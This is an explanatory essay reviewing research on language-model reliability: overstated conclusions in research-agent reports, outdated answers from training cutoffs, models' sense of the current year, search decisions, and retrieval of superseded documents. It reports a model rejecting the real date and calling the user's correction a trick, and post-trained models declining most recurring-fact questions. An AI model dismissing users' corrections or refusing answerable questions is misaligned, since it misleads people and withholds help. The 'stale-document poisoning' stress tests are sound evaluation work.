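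Another of Ferracane and colleagues' dialogues shows where this runs into trouble. Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten, but she is working late too. GPT-4's summary refers to Johnny as "their son". A checker might extract three claims:

- **Greg has to work late.** The dialogue entails this.
- **Betsy can't pick up Johnny.** The dialogue entails this too.
- **Johnny is their son.** The dialogue neither entails nor contradicts this.

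*Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs a checker to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails all of it, and to reject anything doubtful. Under this strict rule, the third claim, "Johnny is their son", fails along with "Johnny is seven years old", which has no basis at all. A reader would probably want to treat those two claims differently.

A looser rule has the opposite problem. If the checker is itself a language model, it has much the same background knowledge as the model that wrote the summary, so it is likely to accept the same inferences. Ferracane and colleagues found that several automatic detectors had difficulty detecting these inferences. Two of their own methods, which prompted a language model to find particular types of error, did better.

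Checking each claim separately can also miss a conclusion that is too strong for the evidence as a whole. For example, a summary of ten studies might conclude that a treatment works and cite one that found a benefit. The claim passes the check because the cited study supports it, even if the other nine found a benefit only in younger patients.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, designed a test for this case. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if it draws on several pieces of evidence, has some support, and is still stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Their method has five steps:

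1. A model extracts the main conclusions from a report, keeping any qualifications.
2. One program searches all the cited documents for evidence in favour of each conclusion, and another searches the same documents for exceptions, limits and contrary results.
3. A model works out which aspects of the conclusion the documents discuss, such as performance or cost.
4. It groups the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point stand side by side.
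5. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

In one example, a report recommends one approach to generating images over Stable Diffusion. A cited paper supports this, finding that people preferred images from its model, Emu3, to those from a version of Stable Diffusion. But the same paper reports a lower score for Emu3 on a standard test. The first search would find only the favourable result, and a checker that stopped there would pass the claim.

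### Overstatement in current research reports

Singha Roy and colleagues applied this method to seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They chose questions that required combining several sources. A score of 3 or more counts as materially misleading, and a score of 4 or more as severe. Combining their results from four sets of questions gives these shares of conclusions:

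| System | Materially misleading or worse | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 50% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 56% | 6% |
| QUEST | 61% | 16% |
| DR Tulu | 63% | 9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 91% | 33% |

The shares cover only main conclusions, so they aren't error rates for all the sentences in a report. They also depend on the judge model, and in Mohammadi's pilot, judges disagreed most about strengthened wording. The difference between 26% and 28% is meaningless, but only a very different judge would close the gap between 26% and 91%.

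The Claude models stood out as the most cautious in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but they no longer do. This doesn't show that Claude got worse, because one study tested summaries of single papers and the other tested reports on many sources. It does make the older advice to choose Claude for scientific summaries look less reliable.

A citation is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the system may not have opened the page. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues find that working with the full documents can reduce smoothing, but Luna was one of the two best systems, so unopened pages can't explain most of the differences in the table. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within any one system there was almost no such relationship, so asking the same assistant to use fewer sources would probably not help much.

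Results are much better on the narrower task of listing a single paper's contributions, which leaves less room for inference than deciding what a whole field has shown. For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 statements in which a model had listed the contributions of machine-learning papers. The papers fully supported 91.7% of the statements and partly supported the rest, a category that would include any overstatements.

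### Marking inferences for the reader

One objection to all these tests is that readers want inferences. A summary of Greg and Betsy's conversation is easier to follow if it explains who Johnny is, and a manager who asks for a meeting summary may care more about the group's overall view than about who voiced each opinion. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its checklist for judging conversation summaries became more lenient after human annotators accepted brief interpretive conclusions, such as one drawn from a set of ratings, if they followed plausibly from the conversation.

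*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that human summarisers also add outside material, but more often on purpose, to give context, while models more often make it up. A rule against all additions would therefore penalise useful context as well as invented details.

The objection justifies including inferences in a summary, but not presenting them as facts. A reader can use a marked inference in the same way as an unmarked one, and can also decide to check it. The phrase "their daughter Peyton" gives the reader no sign that there is anything to check. Marking inferences also avoids having to decide in advance which ones are acceptable, which depends on the reader and the stakes.

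Adding "may" or "possibly" to an unsupported inference does not make it supported. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) examines how models explain data from personal sensors, and notes that "may suggest stress" still overreaches if nothing in the data points to stress. Instructing the models to stay within the evidence reduced unsupported inferences but did not eliminate them. Supplying more data sometimes gave the models more material for unsupported explanations. The paper recommends an answer format that separates observations from interpretations, and a check for unsupported causes or diagnoses before the user sees the answer.

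A good marker gives the basis for the inference, so that the reader can judge it, as in "Cameron has no time to bring Peyton the game. He calls her 'Honey', so she may be his daughter or his partner." For the medical consultation, a safe version would be "They discussed blood sugar. Neither mentioned a diagnosis of diabetes." For a research finding, "in this trial" and the past tense may be enough. That wording should not make the finding much less persuasive, since Peters and colleagues found that people and models together rated past-tense conclusions as slightly more credible than plain present-tense ones.

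Users can themselves ask the assistant to mark its inferences. In his standard request, Illingworth asks it to quote the source sentence behind each claim and to identify where it has described a correlation as a cause. He warns that the model can also invent quotations, so the reader still has to check them against the source.

Markers make a summary longer, and too many would hide the important ones. They can also be attached to the wrong claims. Under the marking guide in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a summary is unfaithful if it weakens or silently corrects a claim in the source, even a false one. If a report states that a study "confirmed" an effect, a summary that says the effect "may" exist misreports that claim. The model should attribute the claim to the source at full strength and put any doubts of its own in a separate sentence.

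## Outdated answers from training data

A model that answers from memory can be wrong even if it has memorised its training text perfectly, because the facts may have changed since that text was written. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 2 who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, who was governor in September 2022, the cutoff date they use for the model. Josh Shapiro was governor by 2024.

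The cutoff doesn't explain every outdated answer. Llama 2 also gave Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when Sharp already owned it. The news about Shapiro came too late for the training data, but the data probably included the news about Sharp, and Llama 2 still gave the older answer.

### How long an answer holds

A fact that can change has a **validity interval**, the period between the date it becomes true and the date it stops being true. For "Barack Obama is the US president", the interval runs from January 2009 to January 2017. An answer is right at time t if:

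**start ≤ t < end**

An answer is only right or wrong relative to a date. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Twitter as an example. On 1 May 2015, a good description of Twitter would have mentioned the 140-character limit and Dick Costolo, who ran the company. Today the same description would be badly out of date.

Training text contains many statements about who holds an office, but it seldom says when they will leave. Some databases similarly store a start date and an end date with each fact, and leave the end date blank while the fact still holds. A model gives an outdated answer when it assumes that a fact that held at its training cutoff still holds, but the fact has since changed.

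A simple illustration shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose a fact changes at a constant rate, once every m years on average, and the cutoff was t years ago. Then:

**chance of at least one change since the cutoff = 1 − e^(−t/m)**

For a fact that changes every four years on average, the chance that it has changed 18 months after the cutoff is 1 − e^(−1.5/4), or about 31%. Other values give the following:

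| Average time between changes | 6 months after the cutoff | 18 months after | 3 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 4 years | 12% | 31% | 53% |
| 20 years | 2% | 7% | 14% |

The first column applies to Claude Fable 5.2 as of December 2026. Even a very recent model would be a poor source for anything that changes several times a year.

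Real facts seldom change at a constant rate. US presidents normally change only on a known day in January, so the chance that the president has changed 18 months after a cutoff may be close to zero or quite high, depending on whether an election fell in between. Some facts also change back. The museum's closing time moves from 17:00 to 18:00 in summer and returns to 17:00 in winter, so a visitor the following December would get the right time from a year-old notice.

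Elbadry and colleagues tested this formula on political leaders, head coaches, company chairs and owners. For each one, they calculated the rate from how often the holder had changed before the cutoff. Given one fact that had changed since the cutoff and one that had not, the formula assigned the higher risk to the changed fact about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did not help with the 8% of questions about facts with no recorded earlier change, because it gave them all a risk of zero.

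### Why the older fact often wins

When someone new takes office, pages naming the previous holder stay online, and pages naming the new one appear only gradually. If the change came shortly before the cutoff, the training data may therefore contain few pages naming the new holder and thousands naming the old one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted phrases of the form "In 2015" in samples of the data behind OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The data ran to December 2023, but the most common year in these phrases was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second. People also write about past years, so the counts don't show when the pages were written, but they do suggest that the final year makes up only a small part of the data.

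The same researchers asked OLMo 2 about 18 things that recur, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics and the most recently appointed British prime minister. They worded each question in three ways and put it to two sizes of the model, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, before and after the first stage of post-training. An answer counted as current if it was right in about 2023, when the training data ended:

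| Answer | Before post-training | After its first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Current at the cutoff | 4% | 25% |
| Real but older | 81% | about 16% |
| Invented | 15% | 5% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 54% |

The newer answers already existed when the training data ended, so the cutoff doesn't explain the 81%. A typical error would be to name PyeongChang, the 2018 host, as the site of the most recent Winter Olympics, although Beijing had hosted them in 2022.

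Post-training replaced most of the older answers with refusals, and only some with current answers. Part of the difference comes from the wording of the prompts. Before post-training, the models were given sentences to complete, such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of", a format unlikely to produce a refusal. Afterwards, they were asked ordinary questions. Answers that were current in 2023 may also mislead someone who reads them now. The expected answers included Joe Biden as US president and Rishi Sunak as British prime minister.

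A model can also give an older answer a higher probability even when it can produce the newer one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open models without post-training (Qwen 2.5 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) on 8,746 handovers, such as one chief executive or head coach succeeding another. For each handover, they compared each model's probabilities for the old and new names, first after a plain question ("Who is the head coach of…?") and then after one with a date from the new person's time in office. They recorded a conflict if the old name was more probable without the date and the new name was more probable with it.

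Conflicts made up 4% (the smallest Qwen) to 10% (Llama) of the handovers for which a model could produce the newer name. Hossain and colleagues then tried two simple remedies on the conflicts. Putting a date before the question produced the newer name in 61–81% of cases, depending on the model. An instruction to give "the current, most up-to-date fact" did so in only 15–42%. This may be because every previous holder was once "current", so the word does little to distinguish between them.

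The result for dates partly reflects how the researchers chose the conflicts, which they did using the models' responses to a very similar dated question. It also concerns which of two given names a model rated higher. When the models wrote freely, they often gave a definition or something else that wasn't a name, and neither remedy reliably got them to give the newer name.

Hossain and colleagues suspect that models give older facts instead of newer ones because the older facts appeared more often in training, which would fit the counts from OLMo 2's data. This explanation is plausible, but they tested it only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families.

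### Two versions of the current year

A language model learns from pages written in many different years, so "current", "last year" and the present tense refer to different times on different pages. Someone who reads "the current prime minister" in an old newspaper can check the date on the front page, but the pages a model learns from often have no date attached.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used two methods to find the year a model treats as current. In the first, they gave the model the words "In 2019 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was" or "were") or in the present or future ("is", "are" or "will"). They repeated this for other years and took the first year in which the past tense was less likely as the current year implied by the model's grammar. In the second, they asked the model for the current year, using ten different prompts.

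The year implied by verb tense comes from pre-training. Across 13 models without post-training, including versions of Pythia, Falcon and Llama 3, it differed from the cutoff by about ten months on average. (A 2024 method, which looked for the month whose text a model predicted best, was off by 2.7 years on the same models.)

The answer a model gives for the current year comes mainly from post-training. Before post-training, the smaller OLMo 2 gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the prompt. Afterwards, its answer was always 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the post-training examples, its answer was 2223.

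Many assistants receive the date in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. To see what this changes, van Adrichem and colleagues told models "The current year is…" for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. In a version of the smaller OLMo 2 that they had trained to expect such a line, the stated year matched the prompt 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by verb tense matched only 1.7% of the time and never left the range from 2019 to 2030. Other open models varied:

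| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Verb tense matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

Further training didn't solve the problem. After post-training on examples with shifted years, the smaller OLMo 2 model stated almost exactly the intended year in all eight trials, but its verb tense matched that year in only one. Editing the weights could shift either the stated year or the year implied by verb tense, but not both together.

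An assistant can therefore give today's date correctly and still write that last year's election "will" take place. These percentages probably make the practical problem look worse than it is, because most of the 351 years were decades or centuries away from the training data, while a real assistant faces a gap of only a year or two. The test also measured grammar, not whether the models' factual answers changed with the date. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a date can help with factual answers if the model has learned the newer fact.

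Prompts that specify a past date can also fail to keep later information out of the answer. When asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015, models mention Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022. Ding and colleagues found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" prevented such errors more effectively than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. Either instruction worked better before the question than after it. Newer and more capable models were no more reliable, perhaps because they can draw on more facts from after the specified date.

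Ding and colleagues had more success with training. They taught two Qwen 2.5 models to judge whether a possible answer to a question used information from after a given date. The share of answers or claims that revealed later information fell by about 42 percentage points in one model and 38 in the other.

### When a model rejects the date

Without a date in the prompt, a model tends to answer as if the current year were one from its training. That year is usually too early, since people may use a model for a year or more after its release.

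Some models also dispute the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a November 2025 post by Andrej Karpathy about a model that kept denying that it was 2025 and "inventing reasons" why he must be tricking it. Two months earlier, Simon Willison had asked Google's Nano Banana for key events of December 2024. It replied that December 2024 was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

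This can do more harm than an ordinary outdated answer, because the model also rejects the user's correction. If a user says that an election has taken place, or pastes in a news report about it, the model may dismiss the news as fake or a joke. A user who isn't sure of the facts might well accept that. Willison's case also shows that a model may refuse to answer a question about a period that its training data covers.

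A model whose only information about the date is its training cutoff can safely infer that the present is later, probably by many months. If a user gives a date a year or two after the cutoff, it is much more likely to be true than to be a trick. Some caution is still reasonable, since people do give models false dates in tests and games.

### How soon an answer will change

A model could handle outdated training data better if it could identify which answers go out of date quickly. Earlier tests such as FreshQA mainly checked whether an answer was current. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) instead ask how soon an answer is likely to change. Their dataset, RecencyQA, sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never" (for example, the chemical symbol for gold).

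They also separate questions whose answers change at a steady rate (stationary) from those whose answers change at a rate that depends on circumstances (non-stationary). The date of an annual conference is stationary because it changes once a year, while the leader of the Olympic medal table is non-stationary because it can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same until the next ones. About 28% of the questions are non-stationary.

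Piryani and colleagues tested six open models with between 7 and 72 billion weights. Given only the question, the models chose the right class 29–40% of the time, compared with about 8% for a random guess. Gemma 3 27B did best after seeing a few worked examples, choosing the right class 52% of the time and either the right class or a neighbouring one 79% of the time. Being off by one class can still matter. In the illustration above, a fact that changes every year has a 78% chance of being out of date after 18 months, and one that changes every four years has a 31% chance.

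Gemma had more trouble with changes in circumstances. The researchers gave it the same non-stationary question in two situations that called for different classes, such as during and between the Olympics. It was right 47% of the time in one situation and 45% in the other, but right in both only 15% of the time. If the results were unrelated, it would have been right in both about 21% of the time, so it seems to have often kept the same class when the situation changed.

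The answer key is uncertain. A language model assigned the classes, and in a sample of 240 questions, the majority view of three graduate students matched its choices 76% of the time. A model that made no mistakes might therefore score well below 100%.

### Right answers with wrong dates

An answer with dates lets the reader judge whether it may be out of date, but only if the dates are right. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, tested whether models give the right dates, using databases that record when each fact started and stopped being true. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, for current facts and told them to state the dates they relied on. One model correctly named Sweden's monarch but gave the wrong date for the start of the reign.

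On facts from Wikipedia, the models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but the right answer with the right date only 35.2% of the time, a drop of 21.7 percentage points. Nearly four in ten right answers therefore came with a wrong date. The drop was 8 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for Gemma 2 27B. About half of the right answers on same-sex marriage laws had a wrong date.

These models are now old. A language model checked the dates, and its judgements agreed with a manual check 91% of the time. Because the instructions required dates, the results don't measure how often models give wrong dates unprompted, but they do show that telling a model to add dates can turn a correct answer into a partly invented one.

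A well-qualified answer doesn't need a full history. If asked who the governor of Pennsylvania is, a model with a September 2022 cutoff could answer: "As of September 2022, the governor was Tom Wolf. Pennsylvania was due to elect a governor that November, so someone else may hold the office now. The state government's website will have the current name." This gives the fact, the model's cutoff date, a reason the fact may have changed and a place to check. It leaves out the date Wolf took office, which the reader doesn't need and the model might get wrong.

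The date in "as of" is easier to get right than the start of a reign or a term, because it is the same for every answer and the developer can put it in the system prompt. But the phrase can still mislead, because it implies that the model's information is complete up to the cutoff, and the 18 recurring facts show that it can be far from complete. For example, "As of September 2022, Toshiba owned Dynabook" would be false, because the company already had a new owner. "The most recent owner I have a record of is Toshiba, but my information may be incomplete" would be safer, though less informative.

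Most answers don't need a note saying when their information was current. If a model added one even to facts that don't change, such as the chemical symbol for gold, readers would soon learn to skip these notes, including those on answers that may be outdated.

### Deciding when to search

Web search can supply facts from after the training cutoff, but in most assistants the model decides whether to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four models released in the first half of 2026 on the same 1,000 user requests. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 requests, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. One assistant may therefore answer a question from its training data when another would search the web.

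Developers' instructions account for some of the difference in how often models search. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. When they gave GPT-5.3-chat the instructions written for o4-mini, its searches rose only from 140 to 169. The models' own tendencies evidently mattered more than the instructions.

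Searching didn't always improve answers. A language model rated the factual quality of each model's answers with and without search, on a scale up to 5, for the requests where that model had chosen to search. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average rating from 2.8 to 3.5 and also improved Grok's and DeepSeek's, but Claude's fell from 3.4 to 3.3. That small drop may mean little, because people's ratings were within one point of the language model's only 67–77% of the time.

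Searches were also fairly rare. In conversations that 310 ChatGPT users donated to the study, about 6% of replies involved a search. The shares for Claude, Grok and DeepSeek were between 3% and 6%. The conversations go back some time and the share has been growing, so the current figure is probably higher.

A model may decide to search because of a single word in the question. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested, and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. But their decisions partly depended on cues in the wording, such as a year or the word "recent". Each model's score was the share of news questions for which it searched and answered correctly, minus roughly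 the share for which it didn't search. The two models scored 0.83–0.85 on questions with a cue and 0.57–0.58 on those without one.

Many questions with changing answers contain no cue that the answer may have changed. For example, "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" is worded like a question about a permanent fact. Adding "as of today" or the year is easy and should make the model more likely to search.

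Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions. It was right 38 of the 39 times it searched, and it abstained on most of the other questions, which is safer than guessing. Pathirage and Srijomkwan had told it to search only for current information or obscure facts. They later discovered that GPT-5 mini had never received this instruction, so the comparison between the two models is not quite fair.

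Searching whenever a model's uncertainty is high works badly for preventing outdated answers, because uncertainty can be very low for a fact that was true for years but has since changed. Elbadry and colleagues tested a range of standard uncertainty measures on six models with up to 9 billion weights. On average, the measures were little better than chance at distinguishing facts that had changed since the training cutoff from facts that had not. Almost a third of outdated answers of one common type had lower uncertainty than a typical correct answer.

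They had better results with a small program trained to read a model's internal activity and predict whether a fact had changed. They then simulated a system that could check only a fifth of its answers:

| How the system chose which answers to check | Outdated answers found |
|---|---|
| Program trained to predict change | 63% |
| Constant-rate formula | 49% |
| The model's uncertainty about its first word | 45% |
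| Program trained to predict correctness | 29% |

The constant-rate formula came second. It needs only a record of past changes, so a developer could use it with any model, including those whose internal activity is not public. The simulation assumed that every check returned the right answer, but a real search may find an old page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns cases where such a page overrides an answer that the model would have got right from memory.

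## Outdated answers from retrieved documents

A retrieved page can be genuine, well written and exactly on the subject, and still give advice that no longer holds.

*Stale-Document Poisoning*, by Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, mentions a case from medicine. Doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Medical bodies later withdrew or narrowed their recommendation to do so.

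Suppose a patient in this position asks an assistant whether she needs a beta-blocker. The software searches for pages that match her question, and an old guideline matches very well because it names the drug and the condition and gives a clear recommendation. A second program, called a re-ranker, sorts the results by how useful they look and puts the guideline first. The model reads it and tells her to take the drug. The answer is faithful to the guideline, and she can follow the citation to the recommendation, but the guideline was written before the withdrawal and doesn't mention it.

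### Why search brings up old pages

Search programs mostly select pages by subject, and an outdated page is usually on the right subject. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a search engine over current and older versions of Wikipedia articles and tested it with questions whose answers had changed. Without adjustment for date, the top five results included a current page 87% of the time and an outdated one 88% of the time. Giving newer pages extra weight reduced how often an outdated page appeared to 50%, but it also reduced how often a current page appeared to 70%.

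Re-rankers can also place outdated passages above current ones. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one passage containing the current answer and 50 others, some outdated and some current but unhelpful. When a re-ranker placed a wrong passage above the right one, the wrong passage was outdated in 84–98% of cases, depending on the re-ranker and the wording of the question. That share partly reflects how many of the 50 other passages were outdated.

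One re-ranker, based on GPT-4o, nearly always ranked the right passage in its top five, but its average score was about the same as if it had ranked that passage second every time. This does a lot of harm if the model reads only the first passage, but little if it reads all five.

Search tools have been of limited help to models answering medical questions. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. The effect of adding search tools ranged from a 3% fall in accuracy to a 14% rise.

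### One old document against a right answer

The model in the beta-blocker case might have answered correctly if it had never searched. Ahmed and colleagues call this failure stale-document poisoning and measure it as follows:

**poisoning rate = right answers that become wrong with the old document ÷ answers that were right without it**

The test uses 317 reversals, each with an official source: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of the legal reversals is the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies.

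In the mildest version of the test, the prompt included the old recommendation under a plain heading that gave its year. On medical questions, this overturned 30% of the right answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. For each model, this instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

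The comparison across subjects used that instruction and also labelled the document "most current". The last row comes from a separate test of GPT-5.5:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 11% (2 of 18) | 13% (2 of 15) |

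GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, so good knowledge of medicine did not prevent it from giving outdated answers from retrieved documents. Its figures for software and policy are based on very few questions.

When Ahmed and colleagues replaced each old medical document with its up-to-date counterpart and kept the same instruction, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly. They also corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong without a document. The models seem to have followed whichever document they received.

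The 30% and 37% are the better evidence of how these two models behave by default, since it is a little unfair to blame a model for following a document when it was told to. But developers do give such instructions, and for good reason. In Mohammadi's pilot, telling models to answer only from the reference material nearly eliminated gap filling. A similar instruction here roughly doubled the damage from an outdated document, so developers who use such an instruction need to keep their documents current.

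All these rates come from a stress test in which the model received a single document, reduced to a sentence or so. They don't measure how often assistants give outdated answers in ordinary use. To estimate that, we would also need to know how often a search returns only superseded advice. If that happened in 2% of searches, and 30% of right answers then became wrong, the model would get about 0.6% of answers wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

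### When the current page is there too

A real search usually returns several pages, and the current one may be among them. This helps, though older models still had trouble. Ouyang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B three passages, one with the current answer and two that were irrelevant, and it answered 93% of the questions correctly and 4% wrongly. After they added one outdated passage, it got 81% right and 15% wrong. The prompt included the current date, each document's date, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

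A newer test found a smaller effect. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 144 questions about fast-changing subjects. The model answered 70.8% correctly when given only the necessary pages and 64.6% when also given outdated ones, a difference of nine questions.

Accuracy fell further, to 55.6%, when the extra pages also included some that answered a slightly different question. For example, if the question is who has won the most Album of the Year awards, an old page lists two sound engineers who were tied at the time, and a 2026 page lists Taylor Swift as having won the most "among artists". A model that relies on the newest page will give the wrong answer. Relying on the newest page nearly always worked in earlier benchmarks, because almost all the misleading pages were older than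 the right one.

The answer keys for these tests also go out of date. When Hu and colleagues checked the keys, they found that 76% of the errors were answers that had changed since the keys were written. A system can therefore lose marks for giving the current answer.

A model that chooses the current guideline may still keep part of the old one. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models both the old recommendations and evidence from the updated guidelines, covering 1,709 changes. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers, gave clinically correct advice in 91.6% and included everything that had changed in 77.9%. In the beta-blocker case, an incomplete answer might report that the advice had changed but not which patients the change applied to.

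Some of these omissions are harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those were clinically wrong. Telling the small model Qwen3 4B to prioritise the updated evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but had little effect on the share that included the whole change.

### The same document on two dates

An old document and a current one recommend different things, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore picked 50 reversals for which official sources state when the earlier advice stopped applying. They showed each model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, which fell once before the advice ended and once after. The model had to choose between the old answer and the current one. They scored it like this:

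**applicability gap = share of old answers while the advice was valid − share of old answers after it had ended**

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table:

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
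|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched answers for only 6 and 7 of the 50 pairs when given dates alone, but for at least 47 when given a stated end date.

The low scores in the first column are partly due to the task. If a guideline dates from 2015 and the question from 2025, the dates alone don't show whether the guideline was replaced in between, and plenty of ten-year-old advice still holds. The model has to recall the change from training or guess. When "this advice applied until June 2023" is added, the model only has to compare two dates, which a large model can do. The results are good evidence for putting end dates on documents, but weaker evidence that models ignore dates.

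Smaller models may follow a document even after labelling it superseded. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it gave wrong answers to 35 of 53 questions it could answer correctly without them.

Ahmed and colleagues also looked at how the date affects the answer inside the two large models. They took two prompts that differed only in the date of the question, one dated while the advice was valid and one dated after it had ended, and copied the model's internal activity at that date from the first prompt into the second. The model then leaned towards the old answer almost as strongly as if the advice were still valid, even though the second prompt's text still gave the later date. Copying the activity at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts,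 changed almost nothing.

In the first layer, this swap is nearly the same as editing the date in the prompt, so its large effect there is unsurprising. The date's influence reached the final decision only in later layers, and the components that carried it also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers. The models therefore seem to judge whether advice is current using a general ability to compare things, not a special mechanism. The experiment used at most 20 questions per model, all of which the model already handled correctly on both dates.

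### Ranking by date

A developer can also try to remove old documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that gives each document this score:

**score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text explicitly mentions one recommendation replacing another**

Suppose the old beta-blocker guideline has a similarity of 0.9 and a recency of 0.4, while the current one has 0.8 and 1.0. If neither mentions a replacement, the old guideline scores 0.65 and the current one 0.90, so the current one ranks higher. But if a website has stamped the old guideline with today's date, its recency rises to 1.0 and its score to 0.95, so it ranks above the current one.

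With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but the rate stayed above 50% in all four combinations of model and field. Without dates, the results ranged from 4 points better to about 1 point worse. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, so it did worse than a search that ignored dates.

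Favouring new documents also makes ranking worse when the answer hasn't changed. In a comparison by An and colleagues, one method that rewards recency raised the ranking score on changing facts from 62 to 78 out of 100, but lowered it on other questions from 61 to 40. They got a better balance by searching for well-worded instructions for a language model that re-ranks the documents. The instructions that worked best for changing facts scored 79 on those questions and 59 on the others.

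### The date on which software fetched a page

A retrieved page may have several dates attached. One of them, the collection date, records only when software fetched the copy, so it doesn't show whether the content is current. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this date still affects answers.

Researchers gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page, each with its revision date. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The August 2024 version has him at the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the 8 July 2025 version has him at the Boston Bruins. The researchers then assigned the two versions collection dates of 16 and 17 July and swapped the dates, although the right answer is the Bruins in both cases.

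In tests of five open models on 595 pages, accuracy fell by 38 to 51 percentage points when the older version of a page had the collection date that matched the question. Qwen 2.5 72B dropped from 77% to 28%. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by at least 38 points after the researchers told the models not to choose a version by its collection date.

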